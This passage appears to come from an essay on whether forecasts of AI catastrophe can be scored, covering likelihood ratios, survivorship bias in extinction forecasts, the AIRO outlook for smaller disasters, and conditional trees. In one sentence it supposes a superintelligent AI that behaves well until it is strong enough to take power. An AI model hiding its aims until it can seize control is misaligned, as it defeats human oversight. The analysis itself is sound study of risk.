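Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years and another gives 1%. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the first will have given that outcome 90% and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. A reader who had trusted the two equally should then be 52% confident in the second and 48% in the first. The four benchmark results in the tournament separated the two groups by a larger factor, even when counted as one surprise.

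If both forecasters repeated their figures each decade, and each decade were an independent test, it would take about 32 decades without a catastrophe for the likelihood ratio to reach 20. Forecasts with shorter deadlines are even harder to tell apart. For 2030, the superforecasters give 0.01%, and the institute's current expert panel gives 1% if progress is rapid. These figures differ by a factor of 100, but if no catastrophe occurs by then, the likelihood ratio between them will be 1.01.

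A catastrophe would settle the matter much faster, because a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance would have assigned it ten times the probability of one who gave it 1%. Survivors could record the result if the catastrophe fell short of extinction.

Only survivors can score forecasts of extinction, which biases the scores toward low estimates. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction over ten years at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and the first is right. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds with that risk, humanity survives in about 900, and no one is left to check the forecasts in the other 100. Everyone who can check will therefore find that the 1% forecaster has a better Brier score than the 10% forecaster, and that someone who said 0% has an even better one.

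Election forecasters can be scored on hundreds of elections, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable set of outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no validated method lies behind these estimates, and the passage of time alone will not weaken that objection.

### Forecasting smaller disasters

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) tries to avoid the problem by forecasting AI disasters of several sizes, from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that its AI forecasters estimate an 8.5% chance of a disaster of the largest size, from any cause, by 2050. They put the chance of one caused by AI below 5%, so AI accounts for at most about three-fifths of the risk they estimate.

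Forecasts of smaller disasters can be scored. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI accident that kills a thousand people a 5% chance each year and another gives it 30%. Ten years without such an accident would be 21 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, compared with 1.1 times in the case of catastrophe. Smaller disasters may well happen. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. If such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters both give it an even chance of happening by 2035.

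The results will be evidence about the largest disasters only if small and large ones have related causes. Members of the institute's panel most often expected the smaller events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A forecaster might become very good at predicting those without learning anything about whether a superintelligent AI would try to take power. Such an AI might cause no small disasters if it behaved well until it was strong enough to succeed.

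The relation between size and frequency also has to hold over a factor of 800,000, from a thousand deaths to about 800 million, a tenth of humanity. The next table compares three guesses about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, assuming that AI causes one disaster a year that kills at least a thousand people.

| When the death toll is ten times as high, disasters are | Chance per decade of one that kills a tenth of humanity |
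|---|---|
| Half as frequent | 15% |
| A third as frequent | 1.5% |
| A tenth as frequent | 0.001% |

All three guesses fit the same number of small disasters. To choose between them, a forecaster would need enough disasters of different sizes to see how frequency falls as size increases, and would still have to assume that it keeps falling at the same rate for disasters far larger than any observed. Earthquakes and wars have long records that help with this, but there is no such record for AI disasters.

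Small disasters can also prevent large ones. If an accident that kills a thousand people leads governments to regulate AI strictly, it may reduce the risk of catastrophe over the following decades, and a forecaster who treats it only as a warning will raise their p(doom) when they should lower it. If governments do nothing, the same accident suggests both that AI is dangerous and that governments may not act on later warnings. A forecaster therefore has to predict the response to an accident before deciding how to revise their estimate.

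Another difficulty with AIRO is that its forecasters are AI systems, which have underestimated AI progress as people have. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking a system to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress doesn't fix this, because the system gives higher numbers for every question about AI without working out what those views imply. No one has shown that AI systems can forecast accurately decades ahead either, since the one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts tested people.

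Another approach is to look for early events, not necessarily disasters, that would change people's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to build "conditional trees", whose branches show how the chance of a catastrophe would differ depending on whether some nearer event happens. By the institute's measure, the resulting questions were about nine times as informative about extinction by 2100 as questions from existing forecasting platforms. That measure depends on how far the experts expect each answer to move their own estimates, so a question can score highly because they all agree that it matters, even if they are wrong.
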